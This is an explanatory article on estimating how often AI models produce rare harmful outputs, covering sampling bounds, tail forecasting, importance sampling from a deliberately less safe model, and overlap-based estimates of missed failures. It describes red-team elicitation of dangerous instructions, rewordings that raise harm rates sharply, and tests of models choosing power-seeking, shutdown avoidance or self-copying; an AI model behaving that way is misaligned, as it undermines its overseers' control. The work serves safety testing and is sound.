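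## What a test with no failures says about rare ones

A week of testing without a new failure is still evidence about what remains, but its value depends heavily on how many tests the week included. Suppose a failure occurs in a proportion p of all uses, and testers run n independent tests that resemble those uses. Their chance of seeing the failure at least once is:

P(seen at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

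If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have only a 9.5% chance of revealing it. Testers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance. After release, it would occur about 100 times per million uses.

### What a clean test rules out

Testers usually don't know p, so they use a clean result to estimate an upper limit for it. By convention, this limit is the failure rate at which all n tests would pass only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

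| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But a company that has run 1,000 tests without a failure and has no other evidence can't rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses. AILuminate has 12,000 prompts but only 1,000 in each category, so a chatbot with a perfect privacy score could still fail on 0.3% of similar prompts.

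The rule also assumes that the scorer catches every failure. If the scorer misses a share m of them, the bound rises to 3/(n × (1 − m)). Volunteers in one search experiment missed 30% of rare targets, and a scorer who did the same would raise the bound for 1,000 tests only from 0.3% to 0.43%. But a judge with no category for a failure may miss it every time, and then no number of clean tests can limit how common that failure might be.

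Independence matters too. A thousand rewordings of one question provide less information about other questions than a thousand different questions would.

### Asking the same question again

A model may answer even a triggering input safely almost every time, so a single try can miss the failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests from a published collection to five fairly small, openly available models. For each request, they checked one answer generated by always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 answers sampled at random. They used another model to classify each answer as harmful or not.

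| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who tried each request once would have rated four of these models as nearly equal.

The judge's mistakes could explain part of the rise. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false flag. But so few of Olmo's answers were flagged that, even if every flag was a mistake, the judge's error rate on them was only about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, mistakes would explain about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points, unless the judge made mistakes more often on Llama's answers.

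Angell and colleagues also give an example of what small probabilities mean in use. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will produce one harmful answer a day on average. (Some days would have several and others none, so about 63% of days would have at least one.)

### Forecasting from a small test

Sampling every request 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, and a popular model may receive billions of queries a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore tried to predict the worst results of a large release from a small test. They used the fact that queries with safe answers can differ widely in their elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer is harmful. One query might produce a harmful answer once in a billion samples and another once in a thousand.

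Their method starts by measuring the elicitation probability p of every query in the test. It then converts each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and keeps the ten highest scores. Finally, it fits a straight line to those ten points:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds, and a and b come from the fit. Extending the line to a much larger n gives the score to expect from the worst of that many queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, predicts a line of this kind for many distributions once n is large enough.

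The line means that if we write the highest elicitation probability as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, which is a third in this invented example.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

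A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude that helps with harmful requests wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most of the experiments, the behaviour being tested was one fixed sentence of instructions, because researchers can calculate its probability without sampling. The team used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 queries and the chance of at least one harmful output among up to 500,000. They compared the results with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for the extreme ones.

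The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Extreme-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

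The extreme-tail method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even large relative errors made little practical difference, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

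In safety testing, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The extreme-tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the extreme-tail method errs slightly towards caution.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when some query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

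Jones and colleagues also applied it to ordinary use, with 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller where a developer most needs a forecast, on questions where no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above one half. Forecasts for those questions were off by 14 points, against 18 for the baseline.

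The forecasts covered at most 5,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but checking this would cost too much. They also drew the test and "deployment" queries from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to it. Ten queries determine the line, so a different small test can produce a different forecast.

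### Borrowing samples from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to measure elicitation probabilities for whole answers. They build an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity as it writes, which makes harmful answers more common. They then sample from the unsafe version and correct for the change, a technique called importance sampling:

estimated probability = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × P(answer from real model) / P(answer from unsafe version)]

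Suppose 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate of these answers from the real model is then 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A tester would need about 100,000 samples from the real model to see ten such answers, but only 50 from the unsafe version. In practice, the reduction is smaller because the ratio varies widely between answers. In the experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

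That comparison can't validate the smallest estimates. The researchers checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. This usually excludes requests whose true probability of a harmful answer is well below 1 in 10,000. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

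Because this measure takes less compute, Angell and colleagues could use it to study how much wording matters. They had Grok-3 write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, none designed to trick the model being tested. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most effective rewording. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates tended to produce harmful answers sooner. So even thousands of harmless answers to one wording can be poor evidence of how a model will respond to another.

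They also used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, and the predictions were about new wordings of familiar requests. The larger group was also only a little over twice the size of the smaller one. For both reasons, this was a much easier test than using a trial to forecast risk in a public release.

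The method requires access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which outside testers rarely have. The experiments used single questions to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. They did not test agents on long tasks.

### Judging an estimate of a tiny probability

Estimates of very small probabilities are hard to score. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has the same squared error as an estimate of two in a million, even though only the estimate of zero implies that the failure can't happen. Measuring error in powers of ten penalizes an estimate of zero too harshly, because its error is then infinite.

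Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a score with a large but finite penalty for an estimate of zero. Users can choose how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. The score is "proper", meaning that an estimator can't improve its expected result by reporting anything other than its best estimate.

They used the score to compare methods on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a model's top choice after a random input would be a particular word or part of a word. Earlier researchers had run about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of input, so the true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, were roughly known.

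Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. QLD, which recombines pieces of the model's internal activity from different inputs, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into stages. If a random internal state has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the first stage, and each stage leads to the next with the same chance, six stages give a probability of one in a million, even though no single stage is hard to observe.

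Their method did best on two of the three models when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, and roughly tied with QLD on the third. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did best because it mostly overestimated. A company worried about a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer QLD, but one with few staff to investigate alarms might not.

These results are far from enough to support a release decision. The models are tiny, and the estimates are for a single word rather than a harmful behaviour. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest outputs, since a rate of one in a billion means about four occurrences in 4.3 billion inputs. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and say the estimates do not certify a model as safe.

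### Failures with no definition

Each of these methods needs a definition of the failure in advance. Jones and colleagues specified a sentence, a keyword or a multiple-choice answer, Angell and colleagues relied on a judge of harm, and Parulekar and Liu chose a word. The methods therefore help with rare failures only if someone has thought to define them. A judge with a broad criterion such as "anything harmful" might cover some unlisted failures, but only those it recognises.

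Estimating what testers have left out requires a different approach, based on the pattern of failures already found. Ecologists have the same problem when they collect insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed.

One answer is the Good–Turing estimate. If testers have recorded n failures, and n₁ kinds of failure appeared exactly once, then:

P(next failure is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ / n

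Suppose a red team has recorded 200 failures, including 12 that were each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. This estimate comes from treating each of the 200 failures in turn as the next one and checking whether the other 199 include one of the same kind. Only the 12 one-off failures would have been new.

The 6% could consist of one fairly common kind of failure or a thousand very rare ones, and the formula ignores how serious they are. It is also unreliable for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any true frequencies, as long as the samples are independent. At 95% confidence, the bound is 36 percentage points for 200 failures and 5 points for 10,000. Typical errors should be smaller, but with 200 failures, 6% is only a rough estimate.

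The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its failures. If it treated wrong doses of two different drugs as different kinds, more kinds would contain only one failure and the estimate would rise. If the team has to put every failure into a fixed set of categories, it can miss new kinds altogether.

For a checklist, the most important condition is that the next failure comes from the same sort of testing as the earlier ones. If all 200 came from prompts based on a hazard list, the estimate is the chance that more prompts from that list would expose something new. An estimate near zero could mean that the testers have exhausted the list while the system still has many other failures.

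### Experience from fuzzing

The most relevant tests of the Good–Turing estimate come from fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to find inputs that crash it. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each path an input takes through the software's code as a species, and ran a widely used fuzzer on the image-processing library libjpeg-turbo.

After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and caused no crashes. It had found 4,944 routes, 447 of which had occurred only once. Here n counts all inputs, not just failures, so the chance that the next input would take a new route was about 447 in 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. Since an undiscovered crash would be on a new route, this is also an upper bound on the chance of finding one with the next input. (The rule of three would give a tighter bound for crashes, about 5 in 100 million, if the inputs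 were independent.)

The Good–Turing estimate was far steadier than the usual guide, the time since the last discovery, which would have misled a tester at both 12 and 24 hours. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had found nothing new for 18 minutes, but the estimated wait for a new route was only about a minute and a half. At 24 hours, the latest discovery was only 31 seconds old, but the estimated wait had grown to 15 minutes.

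Böhme also estimated the total number of routes, including those not yet found, with a formula from ecology called Chao1. Here S is the number found, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice:

estimated total ≈ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

At 12 hours, this gives 4,944 + 447² / (2 × 70), or about 6,370. At 24 hours, the fuzzer had found about 5,100 routes and the estimated total was about 5,200. Böhme suggests that a researcher might reasonably stop there, but by the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392. The estimate was first too high and then too low, though never by more than about a fifth of the final figure.

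One likely reason is that the fuzzer adapts, using inputs that reach new code as starting points for more, so its samples are not independent. In the same trial, Böhme used the first ten minutes to forecast that the fuzzer would run 71.7% of the program's statements within 15 minutes. It ran 83.3%, because it suddenly reached a new area of the code. Human red teamers and automated auditors also follow up promising results, so forecasts based on their early findings could fail in the same way.

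Across six programs and a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer tried more inputs. He says they cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a similar limit for security, where the estimate doesn't account for what an attacker with more resources or a better fuzzer than the tester could find.

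### Two testers and their overlap

Capture–recapture, another method from ecology, estimates how many failures exist from the overlap between searches. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later checks how many of a new catch have marks. If most do, the lake probably holds few other fish. For two testers who search the same system independently:

estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both

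The estimate of about 147 possible failures for the two NHS hospital teams came from this formula. The formula assumes that testers work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find, and a shared checklist violates both assumptions.

Suppose a system has 40 failures, 10 of which are on a checklist that two testers use. Each tester finds all 10 listed failures and has an independent 10% chance of finding each of the other 30, so each finds 13 failures on average. Each unlisted failure has a 1% chance of being found by both testers, so on average they have the 10 listed failures and 0.3 unlisted ones in common.

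estimated total = (13 × 13) / 10.3 ≈ 16

Together the testers have found about 16 different failures, and about 24 remain, all of them unlisted. Yet the estimate implies that they have found practically everything. The list led both testers to many of the same failures, and the more two searches overlap, the fewer remaining failures the formula estimates.

Separate checklists cause the opposite error. Suppose each tester gets a different list of 10 failures, finds everything on it, and has a 10% chance of finding each of the other 30 failures. Each tester finds 13 on average, but only 2.2 of those are found by both, so the estimated total rises to about 77 when the true total is 40. Together the testers find about 24 different failures, compared with 16 when they share a list, so separate lists are better for searching even though they make the estimate much too high.

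Leaving out the listed failures and applying the formula to the rest can correct the estimate, but this needs either more testers or much more thorough ones. In the example with a shared list, each tester finds 3 unlisted failures on average, and an average of 0.3 are found by both. Putting these averages into the formula gives the correct total of 30. In a single test, though, the two testers would share no unlisted failures about 74% of the time, and the formula would then involve dividing by zero.

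### How well the overlap method has worked

Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the early days of their field, and their results suggest what AI testers could expect from it. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested six versions of the method on real inspections. Professionals at a NASA centre had each searched requirements documents for defects on their own. One of these documents, a 17-page specification for a cash machine, had 29 known defects.

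The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and some fell far short. The true shortfall may have been even larger for the NASA documents, because their "known" defects were those people found later in development, and some defects may never have been found.

The likely cause is that some defects are easy to find, so most inspectors find them, and the large overlap makes the document look nearly clean. A shared checklist creates a similar problem. Briand and colleagues recommend a capture-recapture model that allows defects to differ in difficulty, used with the jackknife estimator, which relies heavily on defects that only one inspector found. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations made the same recommendation, but that more practical experience with the method was needed.

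The jackknife would only partly solve the checklist problem. If four testers shared the list in the invented example, they would find about 20 of the 40 failures between them, and the simplest jackknife would estimate the total at about 27. That is better than 16, but still 13 too low. Four testers may also be more than a project can spare. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) calls this requirement the main problem with the method.

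Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the estimates were too low in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and tried to correct them with a filter based on experience. According to Briand and colleagues, the filter separates defects that many inspectors found from the rest, then makes an estimate for each group. This improved the results, but the inspectors were reading a text with spelling and grammar mistakes rather than software. AI testers could similarly separate listed from unlisted failures if they found enough unlisted ones to compare.

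Another early approach was to plant artificial defects and use the share testers found to estimate the number of real ones. If testers find 8 of 10 planted defects and 40 real ones, the estimate is about 50 real defects in total. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted defects are usually much easier to find. If testers catch only 40% of the real defects, the true total is 100. The same objection applies to planted-failure tests of AI models when researchers use them to estimate how many real flaws an auditor would miss.

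The method works better with many testers, and companies that pay crowds to test software have plenty. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a system that treats each batch of reports as another catch. In one example, six batches contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared in only one batch, and the system predicted a total of 24. An AI company could apply this to a public red-teaming event, but if the organisers gave everybody the same list of harms, the batches would overlap for the same reason the two testers' findings did.

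Adding testers can't correct the estimate for failures that none of them could find. If the system in the example had another 20 failures that appeared only in Swahili, and all the testers worked in English, neither the overlap nor the estimate would change.
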